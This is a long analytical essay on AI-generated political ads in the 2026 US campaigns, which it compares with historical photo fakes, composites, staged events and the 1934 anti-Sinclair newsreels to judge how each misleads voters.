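A label that stays on screen remains when a video is clipped, but it can be too faint to notice. In the Republican Senate committee's March ad, a synthetic Talarico reads his old posts. According to KEYT, the words "AI GENERATED" appear in small text for about three seconds, then become smaller and fainter for more than a minute while he speaks, and appear slightly larger for the last five seconds. Campaigns could make labels large and keep them on screen throughout, but few have a reason to.

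Satire can also mislead when someone reposts it without its warning. DW traced a false story that El-Sayed had received 1.4 million votes in Detroit, which has about 480,000 registered voters, to a Facebook page that openly labels its content as unreal. Other pages reposted the story without that label. An analyst should therefore classify the copy people see, and treat a clip or repost as a new image with a new publisher.

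The synthetic Talarico in the March ad reads genuine posts, so a fact-checker who looked up each one could pass the whole script, including the invented asides between them. Reuters quotes one of these asides, "So true. So true", and the script published by the NRSC includes another, "Oh and best for last!" The third step therefore has to cover every sentence, including those that look like filler.

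Two ads about Talarico's border remark show a limit of the procedure. He said that the border should have "a giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door". *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an AI ad by the conservative group Citizens for Sanity in which he rolls out a mat in front of a border fence while men with guns cheer. PolitiFact examined a Paxton ad that quotes him accurately but stops before he mentions the lock. The quotation passes the third step because its record claim is true: Talarico spoke those words. But it misleads voters about his policy in the same way as the AI ad.

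The third mistake is to confirm only that an event happened. Critics objected to an ad by Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman from Texas, that used AI to make her crowd look bigger. If the record claim is "Crockett drew a crowd", the ad counts as accurate. A better claim is "Crockett drew a crowd of this size", because the size is what her campaign changed. Similarly, for the arrest photograph, "Agents arrested Levy Armstrong" is true but leaves out the only thing the White House altered. A good record claim therefore includes whichever detail the sender had a reason to falsify.

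### The makers' defences

The White House defended the arrest picture as a meme, but such a joke depends on viewers recognising it. Zach Henry, the Republican consultant who praised the White House's social media work, doubted that all of them would. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump’s use of AI images pushes new boundaries, further eroding public trust*, he expected heavy internet users to get it at once, but said their grandparents might not, and would ask about it because it looks real. The White House's statement to NOTUS weakens the defence further. It told NOTUS that the account often posts memes, and in the next sentence that pictures of detainees whom President Trump had presented to the press "were not digitally altered". The White House was asking the public to trust some of its pictures as records, but people had no way to tell which ones it meant because the others were not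 marked.

Satire is a stronger defence when the joke itself makes clear that the scene is artificial. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, opened an ad with the on-screen line "We asked AI what a truthful Kathy Hochul ad would look like", then showed a man offering the governor crack outside a police precinct. Viewers who read the line know that the scene was not filmed. In Pennsylvania, a synthetic Governor Josh Shapiro says in Stacy Garrity's ad that AI created it, then says that he fast-tracked data centers after "they handed me $5 million in political contributions". Viewers can tell that the recording is fake, but the accusation about the money is a factual claim that needs separate checking.

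Paxton's supporters say that he used Talarico's own words, a defence that appears in the headline of Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026). The article's summary also calls the speech a "fictional monologue". Both descriptions are partly right. The defence addresses whether Talarico has expressed such views, but not the record claim, which is that he gave this speech. The ad has problems even as a set of quotations, because Gore (2026), in *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity*, found that some of the statements are missing their context. The Advocate asked Paxton's campaign why it had not used authentic video, and got no reply.

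Front Line Action told CNN that its ad was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in reporting and records about him and people "associated with or supportive of his campaign". *Mike Rogers falsely ties Abdul El-Sayed to Twitch streamer's 9/11 comments* (McCullough, 2026) confirms that El-Sayed campaigned with Piker in April and that Piker said in 2019 that America deserved the September 11 attacks, a remark he later walked back. But *NO Evidence Abdul El-Sayed 'Celebrated 9/11'* (Payne, 2026) quotes El-Sayed saying "I don't think 9/11 was justified" in an April interview. The "Celebrate 9/11" card is therefore based, at most, on what Piker said seven years earlier. The invented family photograph has even less support. Joint campaign events are evidence that El-Sayed and Piker are political allies, and a real photograph from one of those events would have shown that.

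## Comparing with retouched and composite photographs

Political operatives were faking images of their opponents with other people decades before Front Line Action put Abdul El-Sayed in a fake family photograph with Hasan Piker. How much an old fake helps in judging a new one depends mainly on whether both make the same record claim. Some of the famous older fakes make no record claim, while others show meetings that never took place.

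### Lincoln's borrowed body

The print of Lincoln's head on Calhoun's body, often cited as an example of early fakery, is a poor comparison for almost any deepfake. Mississippi State University's catalogue credits it to William Pate, who worked from Alexander Ritchie's 1852 engraving of Calhoun and a photograph of Lincoln that Anthony Berger took in 1864. The Lincoln Memorial Shrine credits Thomas Hicks instead. Whoever made it also changed the words on the papers on the table. According to the Bronx Documentary Center, Calhoun's "strict constitution", "free trade" and "the sovereignty of the states" became "constitution", "union" and "proclamation of freedom".

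Engravers routinely reused bodies from earlier portraits to avoid designing new ones. A print at Brown University puts Lincoln's head on Henry Clay's body, and the same body and background had already been used for the presidential candidate John C. Frémont in 1856. Engravers made Lincoln look like a great statesman because many people felt that his photographs did not.

Buyers could see that the print was an engraving, so they had no reason to think that Lincoln had been photographed in that pose. There was little to expose until people began mistaking the print for a photograph more than a century later. Among the AI images of 2026, the fan videos of Spencer Pratt as Batman are the most similar to the print.

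### Removing people from Soviet photographs

In April 1937, a photographer took a picture of Stalin walking beside the Moscow-Volga Canal with Nikolai Yezhov, the head of his secret police. The state executed Yezhov in 1940. A book about Stalin published in Moscow that year, which the photography site Luminous-Lint catalogues, has the picture without Yezhov. Retouchers had painted canal water where he had stood.

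The historian Jessica Werneke told DJangi that the art departments of official publications, journals and newspapers did most of this work. According to NewseumED's *Photographic Lies in Stalin's Russia*, they used airbrushes, ink and scalpels. When retouchers removed a person, they had to invent whatever that person had been covering. According to a review from the Hoover Institution, taking Abel Yenukidze, another victim of the purges, out of a group portrait with Uzbek party leaders meant re-creating part of his neighbour's suit. The practice continued after Stalin's death, and a 1967 book of Lenin photographs included a picture from 1919 with Trotsky and Lev Kamenev missing.

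These pictures are false records of who was there. Stalin did walk by the canal, and almost everything left in the frame is genuine. The alterations were exposed late, mainly by the collector David King, who matched altered prints with surviving originals and published them in 1997. The retouchers had little reason to fear exposure at the time because the government that ordered the changes also controlled the press.

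King was not sure that all the retouching was meant to deceive. In New Zealand Geographic's *Time machine*, he asks why so much of it was crude, and wonders whether the regime wanted readers to notice the gaps and take them as a warning.

### The Tydings composite

The best-documented older fake is a 1950 picture showing Senator Millard Tydings, a Maryland Democrat, listening intently to the Communist leader Earl Browder. Tydings had chaired an inquiry into Senator Joseph McCarthy's charges of disloyalty in the State Department, and McCarthy accused him of a whitewash. After Tydings lost his seat, a Senate subcommittee heard 49 witnesses about the campaign against him. Its findings, published in the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Maryland Senatorial Election of 1950* (1951), describe in detail how the picture was made.

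The picture appeared in *From the Record*, a four-page tabloid supporting Tydings' Republican opponent, John Marshall Butler. Garvin Tankersley, assistant managing editor of the Washington Times-Herald, supervised the work. He had genuine photographs of both men at the hearings, but none showed them close enough together, so he chose a 1938 picture of Tydings listening to election returns and a 1950 picture of Browder testifying. The newspaper's staff reversed the picture of Browder, trimmed the two to fit and photographed the result. The Times-Herald charged $1,440 for all its work on the tabloid, including half a million printed copies. Baltimore printers had quoted $2,000 to $4,000 for the printing alone.

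The caption called the image a "composite picture", so its makers could say they had hidden nothing, as the sponsors of the March ad about James Talarico later did. The subcommittee thought the picture still gave an immediate impression of a real photograph. The caption also misquoted Tydings. In it, he responds "Oh, thank you, sir" after Browder clears Owen Lattimore, a State Department consultant, and others. In the transcript McCarthy quoted to defend the picture, Tydings says only "Thank you, sir", after Browder answers a question about two different men. The added "Oh" has much the same effect as the gushing asides in the Talarico ad.

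Butler's campaign had 303,206 copies of the tabloid distributed in the last days before the election, and Tydings replied in the press and on the radio the day before the vote. Butler won by 43,111 votes. The subcommittee concluded that the tabloid had some effect but was not the dominant influence, and that nobody could measure its effect. According to the Arkansas newspaper The Courier News, Tydings had attributed his defeat to the Maryland Democratic party.

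The subcommittee condemned the picture but did not recommend unseating Butler, because the Senate had no rule against what his campaign had done. It asked for a law against composites that misrepresent a candidate and wanted the drafters to consider voice recordings and motion pictures as well as newspaper pictures. McCarthy agreed that composites were generally improper in campaigns but argued that this one was fair because it showed how Tydings had really treated Browder. Front Line Action made a similar argument when it called its ad "grounded in" El-Sayed's public statements.

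Popular accounts of the case are less reliable. Museum of Hoaxes' *The Tydings Affair* says McCarthy's staff faked the picture. The testimony shows they supplied photographs and text for the tabloid, while the newspaper made the composite. Anyone using an old fake as a precedent should check who made it, since the comparison depends partly on who the sender was.

### Kerry and Fonda

Like the Tydings picture, the 2004 composite of John Kerry with Jane Fonda purports to record a candidate keeping company with someone many voters despised, but it reached the public by a different route. Barrie traces it to a conservative website opposed to Kerry, from which it spread to newspapers and cable television. It carried a false Associated Press credit. Prominent conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh and Sean Hannity seized on it, and the New York Times reported on the search for a connection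 between Kerry and Fonda. Both the picture and its credit were debunked about a week later.

Whoever made the 2004 composite needed only two suitable photographs, Photoshop and some skill. One person with a computer could by then do what Tankersley had needed a newspaper's art department to do. Some of the reduction in the work needed to fake a still photograph therefore came decades before generative models and can't be attributed to AI.

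### Darker pictures of Obama in 2008

Deception is much harder to establish when a campaign may only have chosen an unflattering picture. In the 2008 primaries, Hillary Clinton's campaign aired an ad in which Barack Obama's skin looked darker and his face wider than in the original footage. Political blogs accused the campaign of racial bias, but uploading the ad to the web may have caused both changes.

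In *Bias in the Flesh*, Messing, Plaut and Jabon (2017) looked for a systematic pattern in the general election. They took 534 still images, 259 of Obama and 275 of John McCain, from 126 ads that the two campaigns produced between 1 July and 2 November 2008. Analysts outlined the face in each image, and software averaged the brightness of the pixels inside the outline. The probability that a McCain attack ad contained at least one image of Obama in the darkest quarter was 0.86 for ads that linked him with crime and 0.30 for the others.

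A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers averaged the brightness of all the images in each ad. They argue that one washed-out picture does not cancel out a dark one, which seems reasonable. However, the lightest images of Obama also grew lighter as the election approached, and his own campaign used darker pictures of him, on average, than McCain's campaign did. The study therefore supports a claim about which ads contained the darkest pictures, but not the broader claim that McCain's campaign darkened its images of Obama.

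The darkness of an image cannot show intent. Messing and colleagues say the dark images could have been deliberate, accidental or a by-product of trying to make an opponent look bad, and they do not claim that anyone altered them. Attack ads often use shadow and dark colours whoever the target is, and Messing and Plaut allow in *What color is Obama?* that the makers may only have wanted a foreboding atmosphere. Evidence of intent would have to come from production files or from a witness like Tankersley, who told senators under oath what he had wanted his picture to convey. A genuine frame in heavy shadow is also a true record of what was filmed, however unfair the choice of frame.

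In an experiment, the researchers also showed 630 people a lightened or darkened photograph of Obama, then asked them to complete word fragments that could become words such as "lazy" or "poor". They reported that the darker picture produced 36% more completions that fitted negative stereotypes. Messing later found, in *Replication of 'Bias in the Flesh'*, that a mistake in locating participants had wrongly excluded some Americans, and correcting it cut the increase to about 20%. In a replication with 3,151 people, the increase was between 3% and 6%, depending on which words were counted. A darker picture probably affects what comes to viewers' minds, but only slightly.

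### Choosing the right precedent

Anyone comparing an AI image with an older photograph should first match the record claim, meaning what each picture presents as having happened, because it determines what false belief viewers might acquire. Two pictures from similar senders make poor precedents for each other if one presents a meeting as having taken place and the other only makes somebody look grander. The sender matters next, since people trust an official account more than a stranger's website. The last two factors are the audience, meaning how many people saw the picture and what they were used to seeing, and the chance that the picture is found out, which affects how long a false belief can last.

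On this test, the Tydings composite matches the El-Sayed family photograph very closely. Both show a Senate candidate on close terms with a man many voters dislike, and both came with a notice that disclosed the fabrication but did not undo the deception. The two men in each picture had also appeared together in public, so the makers could have used a genuine picture but chose a more intimate fake. The senders differ somewhat. Front Line Action published under its own name, while the tabloid's named sponsor was the Young Democrats for Butler, a group of about six people whose chairman testified that he first saw the tabloid after it was distributed. The audiences differ too, since most of the tabloids went to Maryland homes by hand or by post. But the record claim is so similar that AI can hardly have made this kind of deception possible. At most, it made the picture easier to produce and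 perhaps more convincing.

In the synthetic video of Talarico, his likeness reads his posts aloud, which a still photograph cannot do. A caption could add a word to what Tydings had said, but readers did not hear him say it.

The nearest precedent for the altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest is probably Time magazine's cover of O.J. Simpson, the former football star. Time's *The politics of perceiving skin color* acknowledges that the magazine ran a "deliberately darkened" photograph of him after his arrest in 1994. In both cases, somebody altered a genuine photograph connected with a real arrest in a way that changed how the arrested person looked. Both alterations made a Black person's skin darker, although nobody has shown that this was the aim in Levy Armstrong's case.

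The Simpson cover is not an exact match even on the record claim. It misrepresented Simpson's complexion, whereas the White House picture shows Levy Armstrong sobbing when she was not. A 1997 Daily Mail picture is closer in that respect. According to Barrie, the newspaper rotated Dodi Al Fayed's head so that he and Princess Diana seemed about to kiss. But that picture concerned a romance, not an arrest.

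The senders differ more, because Time was reporting on somebody else's prosecution, while the White House was publishing a picture of a critic whom its own administration had arrested. The Soviet removals involve a more similar sender, since a government altered the record of its own opponents. But they are a very bad match on the chance of being caught, because Soviet citizens could not compare the two versions of the canal photograph in a newspaper, while Kristi Noem had already posted the original of the arrest picture.

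None of these differences is an effect of AI, since a retoucher could have painted on the tears. By 2026, people had already used AI for this kind of edit. Barrie describes a version of the photograph of Donald Trump raising his fist after the 2024 attempt on his life. Somebody had used AI to make the Secret Service agents smile, and some people took the image as a sign that the shooting was staged. The technique is a close match, but because this edit was made with AI, an analyst cannot use it to show what would happen without AI.

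### Norms against altering photographs

Early photographers freely altered their pictures. An essay by Daniel Immerwahr, quoted in Freethought Blogs' *How dangerous are deepfakes?*, describes how the Civil War photographer Mathew Brady inserted an extra officer into a group portrait of General Sherman and his staff. In 1904, the critic Sadakichi Hartmann wrote that nearly every professional photographer used such tricks. Unaltered photography became an ideal only in the twentieth century, so the Lincoln print is poor evidence that the public has always tolerated fakes.

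By 1950 people clearly objected to such pictures. Butler's campaign manager told the subcommittee that he had disapproved of the Tydings picture, and the campaign's treasurer called it "stupid, puerile, and in bad taste". William Christopher, a campaign worker, destroyed copies of the tabloid on his own initiative because he thought them "an insult to the people's intelligence". Even Tankersley, who saw nothing wrong with the composite, admitted it was not a usual newspaper illustration.

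Newsrooms took such objections seriously. In 1982, National Geographic used digital software to move two pyramids closer together on its cover. Its own staff and outsiders criticized the change, and the magazine soon reversed its position on altering photographs. The forged Associated Press credit on the Kerry composite is indirect evidence that the public trusted news agencies not to fake pictures, since the credit would otherwise have been pointless.

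Campaigns faced much weaker constraints. In the Tydings case, Butler kept his seat, and the journalist who had prepared the tabloid became his administrative assistant. The court case that followed, against Butler's campaign manager, was about unreported money. This fits poorly with Immerwahr's claim that politicians who deal in doctored evidence often face repercussions. The older norm was, roughly, that people condemned such pictures but rarely punished the politicians who benefited.

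### The fakes that nobody caught

The composite of Ulysses S. Grant on horseback went unsuspected for about a century, until Kathryn Blackwell, an assistant in a Library of Congress reading room, felt that something was off while refiling it in 2007. The Hoover Institution review suggests that if only one of the Stalinist fakes had survived, researchers would doubtless have accepted it as genuine.

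Histories leave out the fakes that nobody caught, so anyone who relies on the famous cases will overestimate how often older fakes were exposed and exaggerate how much better AI fakes are at escaping notice. AI can still make exposure harder, however. Investigators exposed most of the older fakes by finding the photographs they were made from. King had the Soviet originals, and the Senate subcommittee had the separate pictures of Tydings and Browder as exhibits. An AI edit of a real photograph can be exposed in the same way, as the White House's was, but a wholly generated picture, such as the El-Sayed family photograph, has no original to find.

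## Comparing with staged events and campaign films

A staged event also has no hidden original, but in this case that is because the footage is itself the original. A fact-checker who looked into a candidate's factory tour would find the footage accurate, even if every worker in it belonged to the candidate's party.

### Pseudo-events

The historian Daniel Boorstin called staged occasions "pseudo-events" in *The Image* (1961). Philosophical Society's *Pseudo-Events & Extravagances* reprints his explanation that a pseudo-event is not spontaneous but "comes about because someone has planned ...". Kadavy's *What is a pseudo-event?* lists Boorstin's other criteria. People create a pseudo-event to get it reported, its relation to reality is ambiguous, and it tends to make itself true, because the event becomes evidence for whatever its planners wanted to illustrate. In Boorstin's example, the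 owners of a hotel want more prestige. Instead of improving the hotel, they get a committee of local notables to celebrate its anniversary, with photographers present. The notables really do come, and afterwards the hotel is a little more prestigious.

A staged event is a pseudo-event arranged for cameras. The footage normally shows what happened, so any false belief concerns something the camera did not record, such as why the politician came or who chose the audience. In *The Press and the President*, a lecture she gave as CBS's White House correspondent, Stahl (1984) describes Ronald Reagan's campaign visits to an Olympics for disabled athletes and to an old people's home. By her account, he had tried to cut spending on both groups. The footage accurately recorded both visits but could still have given viewers a false idea of his budget. Boorstin drew a similar distinction between pseudo-events,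 which he considered ambiguous truths, and propaganda, which he considered appealing falsehoods.

### Site, light, crowd and angle

Bumiller's *Keepers of Bush Image Lift Stagecraft to New Heights* (New York Times, May 2003) describes in unusual detail how a White House stages its images. George W. Bush's staff included a former ABC producer, Scott Sforza, and a former NBC cameraman, Bob DeServi, who handled lighting.

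For the first anniversary of the September 11 attacks, Bush spoke from Ellis Island. The White House moored three barges of rented stadium lights around the Statue of Liberty so that television viewers saw the whole statue lit up behind him. At Mount Rushmore, staff put the best camera platform to one side, where it caught Bush in profile, in line with the four carved presidents. In Indianapolis, according to a local television station, aides asked people behind him to take off their ties because he was about to say his tax cut would help ordinary people. Near Albuquerque, the slogan on the backdrop was too small for most of the audience in the room to read but the right size for viewers at home.

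This is good evidence, since Bumiller names the people responsible and Bush's communications director, Dan Bartlett, discussed the methods openly. The staging doesn't make the record claim false, because Bush stood where he seemed to stand, in front of real people with open collars.

Props can make the record claim of a staged event false, however, so that claim needs checking like any other. In January 2003 Bush spoke about the economy at a trucking company in St. Louis. Volunteers covered the "Made in China" stamps on the boxes beside him with white stickers, and behind him hung a printed picture of boxes marked "Made in U.S.A." Anyone who took the printed boxes for the company's own stock was wrong about what was in front of the camera.

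### Access, and the pictures of Franklin Roosevelt

Controlling access means deciding who may film, from where, and when they must stop. Franklin Roosevelt's White House is the standard example. He could not walk unaided after contracting polio in 1921, and his staff did not allow pictures of him in a wheelchair or being helped out of a car.

Ward's *Fred Hill Film* describes how this worked at the White House Easter Egg Roll of 1935. Three newsreel cameramen were allowed to film only from when the president reached a chosen spot on a railing until he turned to go back in. His bodyguard Gus Gennerich, whose arm he had held on the walk there, slipped behind a pillar while the cameras ran. Frederick Hill, a Nevada rancher who didn't know the rules, filmed the slow walk in both directions.

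The evidence for these restrictions is strong and comes from several independent sources. Time's *The Myth of FDR's Secret Disability*, by the historian Matthew Pressman, cites a trade journal's 1936 report that Secret Service agents seized cameras and tore out the film, and a 1946 survey of White House photographers that confirmed it. An eyewitness in American Heritage recalls an agent exposing a soldier's film at the Naval Academy. In the Los Angeles Times' *Rare film depicts Franklin Roosevelt in wheelchair* (2013), the curator of Roosevelt's presidential museum says that only four of the museum's more than 10,000 photographs show the chair.

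How much the public knew is much less certain. Ward says that most voters had no idea Roosevelt could not take a single step unaided. Clausen, in *FDR's Hidden Handicap*, thinks the secret is a myth, and has good evidence. In 1931 *Liberty*, a magazine that claimed a circulation of 2.5 million, ran an article on whether Roosevelt was fit to be president, with a photograph of his leg braces. *Time* described the braces and canes in 1932. Pressman adds that *Life* printed a distant picture of him in the wheelchair in 1937, but also finds that mentions of the chair were extremely rare. Most likely, attentive voters knew Roosevelt was lame, but few knew how lame. If so, the restrictions affected how severe people thought his disability was, and the popular story of a well-kept secret is a poor precedent.

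### Reagan's pictures and Lesley Stahl's telephone call

Michael Deaver, Reagan's chief image-maker, had worked for him since the 1960s and was White House deputy chief of staff from 1981 to 1985. Deaver told Bumiller he had learned from the job that "what's around the head is just as important as the head".

The best-known story about his methods comes from Stahl. During the 1984 campaign she broadcast a long report saying that Reagan was avoiding the issues and distancing himself from his own unpopular policies. She expected the White House to be angry, but an official rang to thank her and said that viewers had not listened to a word because they were watching wonderful pictures of flags, balloons and a healthy president.

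People often tell this story as proof that pictures beat words. Stahl told it within weeks of the election, which makes it more credible, but she is the only witness to a private call and did not name the caller. Kirkus Reviews summarises a version from a book by the journalist Martin Schram, with different wording and the adviser again unnamed. The abstract of *Debunking a myth* (2000) identifies him as Richard Darman, another deputy chief of staff.

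Stephanie Larson, the political scientist who wrote the article, went back to the broadcast and found that Stahl's script was kinder than Stahl remembered. It acknowledged Reagan's strengths explicitly and criticised him only vaguely, so the words and the pictures mostly agreed. In Dickinson College's *The Power of Campaign Pictures*, Larson says there is little evidence that the visuals outweighed the audio. This is one scholar's reading of one broadcast, but the anecdote has even less support. The anecdote is decent evidence of what somebody in Reagan's White House believed about television, but no evidence of what viewers took in.

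### The aircraft carrier and the drive-through

On 1 May 2003, Bush landed in a Navy jet on the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln, walked across the deck in a flight suit, and later announced the end of major combat in Iraq beneath a banner reading "Mission Accomplished". According to Bumiller, Sforza had been on board for days. The staff timed the speech for the golden light of early evening, arranged crew members in matching shirt colours behind Bush, and placed the banner so that one shot would show both him and the words.

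Bush did fly to the ship and speak there, and nobody disputes that the event was choreographed. Responsibility for the banner is less clear because the White House changed its account. CBS News' *'Mission Accomplished' Whodunit* reports that Bush said in October 2003 that the ship's crew had put the sign up. A spokeswoman then said the White House had ordered it from a private vendor at the crew's request. In Miller Center's *The 'mission accomplished' moment*, Bartlett recalls that Sforza phoned from the ship to ask about the banner, and says he agreed to it without asking whether it would be in the shot. Apart from a Navy spokesman, these accounts come from Bush and people who worked for him, all of whom had reason to play the banner down. The White House also said at first that the ship was too far out for a helicopter and that Bush had to use a jet, but CBS found that it had been within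 helicopter range.

Donald Trump's shift at a McDonald's in Feasterville, Pennsylvania, on 20 October 2024 is the best sourced of these cases. Reporters were there, and the franchise owner confirmed that he had accepted Trump's request. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump visited a Bucks County McDonald's to cook some french fries* (2024) says the restaurant stayed closed to the public while Trump served a few select customers, who had sat in their cars for more than an hour. Durbin (2024), in *McDonald's agreed to Trump event but insists it isn't endorsing a candidate*, confirms the closure and quotes the company's message to its employees. Ahmed (2024), in *Denied free fries?*, repeats a Washington Post report that the customers were prescreened.

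Trump did hand food through the window, but a viewer who saw only a short clip might wrongly suppose that the people in the cars were ordinary customers. Trump also used the visit to press his claim, made without evidence, that Kamala Harris had never worked at McDonald's, and told reporters that he had "now worked for 15 minutes more than Kamala". Genuine footage of Trump at a fryer could not show whether Harris had worked there.

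### The newsreels against Upton Sinclair

Among campaign films, a case from 1934 has more in common with a realistic AI ad than anything Deaver or Sforza arranged.

That August, Upton Sinclair, the socialist author of *The Jungle*, won the Democratic primary for governor of California. He proposed to put the unemployed to work in idle factories and on unused farms, and to impose a special tax on the film industry. Irving Thalberg, MGM's leading producer, responded by setting up a unit to make three short films called *California Election News*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Democracy in Action*, the screenwriter Carey Wilson wrote the scripts and Felix Feist Jr., who normally directed MGM's film tests, shot the footage. Feist used a crew from Hearst's Metrotone newsreel company, according to Greg Mitchell's *How Media Politics Was Born* (American Heritage, 1988).

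The first two films consist of street interviews by an unseen "Inquiring Cameraman". The interviewees divide fairly evenly between Sinclair and the Republican governor, Frank Merriam. But Merriam's supporters include a banker and a grandmother in a print dress, while many of Sinclair's are scruffy or have foreign accents. One Sinclair supporter praises "Upton Saint Clair" as the author of the Russian government. The third film, which cinemas showed a few days before the election, shows a dozen tramps scrambling out of a railway boxcar at Colton and walking towards the camera. The narrator says they mean to settle in California if Sinclair wins.

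Distribution was as important as filming. MGM added the films to its regular Metrotone newsreels, which went to cinemas free, and nearly every cinema in the state showed them. The Los Angeles Times' *How Hollywood producers created the first conservative political attack ads* (2022) notes that the films carried no credits and no MGM logo. The narrator stated the record claim aloud. KCET's *The Socialist Who Won a Democratic Primary* quotes him on his interviewees: "they're not actors; they're nervous. I don't rehearse them; I'm impartial."

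How much of this was false is still uncertain, and retellings have come to claim more than the evidence supports. Mitchell wrote in 1988 that some interviews were legitimate and that bit actors read prepared scripts in others. The Los Angeles Times article says only that Hollywood insiders swore they recognised extras, and that at least a couple of interviews might have been shot on MGM's back lot. In a radio interview for WNYC Studios, however, Mitchell called the footage mainly faked, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The Traumatic Birth of the Modern (and Vicious) Political Campaign* describes the interviewees as actors. The accounts also differ on the boxcar footage, which may be Feist's own from Colton or stock footage from older films. Copies of the films survive, but they don't show who the people in them were. The comparison needs only the cautious version, because a single scripted actor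 makes the narrator's assurance false.

It is unclear whether audiences could tell that the films used actors. Some Sinclair supporters booed, demanded refunds or rioted, and a few managers stopped showing the films, but these reactions may have been to the bias rather than the acting. Other viewers had little reason to suspect the films, since many people got their news from newsreels, which had until then stayed neutral in elections. At a party a few weeks after Sinclair lost by more than 200,000 votes, Thalberg admitted that he had made the films. Mitchell thinks the third film helped seal Sinclair's defeat, but nobody measured its effect, and most of the state's newspapers were attacking him at the same time.

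### Campaign films that show their artifice

The most famous American political ad, "Daisy", makes almost no claim to record real events. Lyndon Johnson's campaign paid to air it once, in September 1964. A small girl counts the petals she is pulling off a flower, then a man's voice takes over with a launch countdown, the camera closes in on her eye, and a nuclear explosion fills the screen. Viewers could see that somebody had directed the girl and edited the footage of her together with film of a bomb. The ad implies that Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, might start a nuclear war, without naming him. People can call this appeal to fear unfair without calling the ad a forgery.

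Biographical convention films are closer to staged events. *The Man from Hope*, which introduced Bill Clinton to the 1992 Democratic convention, mixes interviews with old pictures, including real footage of the teenage Clinton shaking John F. Kennedy's hand. A party that shows a flattering film about its nominee at its own convention isn't hiding who made it, and any distortion comes from what the film-makers left out.

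Staged images differ in how easily viewers can mistake them for footage of real events. In 1988 George H. W. Bush's campaign attacked his opponent Michael Dukakis over weekend leave for prisoners in Massachusetts with an ad showing men in prison clothes filing through a revolving gate. Prisons don't have revolving gates, so few viewers can have thought the scene was news footage. The ad's text was misleading, because the words "268 Escaped" appeared while the narrator was talking about first-degree murderers, and very few of the 268 were murderers. Re-enactments are riskier because they depict events that did happen. *The March of Time*, a newsreel series that began in 1935, often used staged scenes to suit its politics, and a cinema audience could easily have mistaken one for the event itself. Morphing carries the least risk of this confusion. Republican ads in 1994 turned the faces of Democratic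 candidates into Clinton's on screen, and the effect depended on viewers seeing the change.

### Finding the match for an AI image

Many of the AI ads of 2026 are visual metaphors, like the revolving gate. Axios describes an ad from Burt Jones, a candidate for governor of Georgia, in which his rival shovels money into a furnace. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Ken Paxton, during the Republican primary, shared a video made partly with AI in which his opponent, Senator John Cornyn, dances with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Paxton's post explained the metaphor, which came from Cornyn calling Crockett his "dance partner". Crockett's campaign complained mainly that the ad attacked bipartisanship.

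Realism still matters here. In *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (Huo, 2024), the art historian Ara Merjian argues that an AI picture of Taylor Swift endorsing Trump caused a scandal that a comic-strip drawing of the same endorsement would not have. An actor playing Cornyn would fall somewhere between the AI picture and the drawing, because the audience would see that he was not Cornyn.

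The 1934 newsreels are the closest match for a realistic AI ad that invites viewers to take it as a recording. In both, lifelike people deliver scripted lines as if speaking for themselves, and nothing on screen reveals the script. Mallory (2024), in *Upton Sinclair's EPIC Race for Governor vs. the Studios and News Media*, calls them "deep fake newsreels". This stretches the term, because the newsreels used no AI and gave the scripted lines to anonymous voters, never showing Sinclair saying anything he had not said. Their exact counterpart is an AI-made member of the public, like the invented customer in Loeb & Loeb's guidance on advertising.

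Sinclair's enemies did misquote Sinclair himself, but in print. The consultants Clem Whitaker and Leone Baxter took lines spoken by villains in his novels and attributed them to him in cartoons, of which newspapers printed at least three thousand. Baxter later conceded that the quotations were "irrelevant". Paxton's ad combines the two methods, with a lifelike synthetic Talarico reciting reworked quotations in what sounds like the candidate's own voice. In 1934 that would have taken a film studio and a convincing double. The newsreels were worse on disclosure, though, because Thalberg's narrator told the audience that there were no actors, whereas Paxton's ad carried a late notice.

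A staged rally is a poor match for a deepfake of an opponent because the politician at the rally has agreed to be there and says what he or she wants to say. The person in a deepfake has usually agreed to nothing and may be shown saying the opposite of what they think. KEYT describes an ad that put the Republican Wesley Hunt in invented scenes holding a Pomeranian, to mock him as a "show dog", with no AI notice. Lighting and crowd selection could not have produced those scenes without Hunt's help.

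Staging is a fair comparison for an AI-enlarged crowd, such as the one critics saw in Crockett's ad. KEYT reports that her campaign would not answer directly when journalists asked whether the image was AI-generated. If it was, the campaign could have sought a similar effect without AI by booking a smaller hall, busing in supporters, or placing the camera low and close so that the back rows seemed endless. Each of these methods aims at the same false belief, that more people came on their own than did. But if a tight shot shows two hundred people, at least two hundred came, and an AI-enlarged crowd guarantees no such minimum.

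### Whether staging deceives more effectively

Staging is arguably the more effective deception because nothing in it is false. Users of X could attach a note to an AI picture of a crying child in a flood after Hurricane Helene in 2024, and Senator Mike Lee deleted his post sharing it. Nobody could attach a similar correction to the McDonald's footage. News organisations also broadcast staged pictures, sometimes in critical reports. A New York Times/CBS News poll taken soon after the carrier landing found that 59% of Americans thought the way Bush announced the end of combat was appropriate and not an effort at political gain.

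Part of this advantage is smaller than it looks, because exposing a fake does not always stop people from using it. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member, kept the picture of the child up and wrote that it did not matter where the photo came from. The claim about effectiveness also relies heavily on Stahl's telephone call. Comparing how much viewers believe staged and generated scenes would require an experiment.

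Defenders of staging can reply that a politician cannot deny having been at a staged event. Bush had to land on a real ship, in front of cameras that his opponents could also use. By the autumn, Time reported, the Democrats who had denounced the landing were eager to replay it, and *White House says banner has cost Bush* (Hunt, 2008) reports that his own White House said the banner had hurt him. Dukakis rode in a tank in 1988 to look strong on defence, and Bush's father put the footage in an attack ad. A politician can disown a generated scene as somebody else's joke or a mistake by junior staff, but Bush could not disown his walk across the deck that way.

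The reply is correct about attendance, but staged pictures mostly mislead about other things. Reagan could not deny that he had visited the old people's home, but the visit did not commit him to anything on the budget.

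## Testing whether AI fakes are believed more than older fakes

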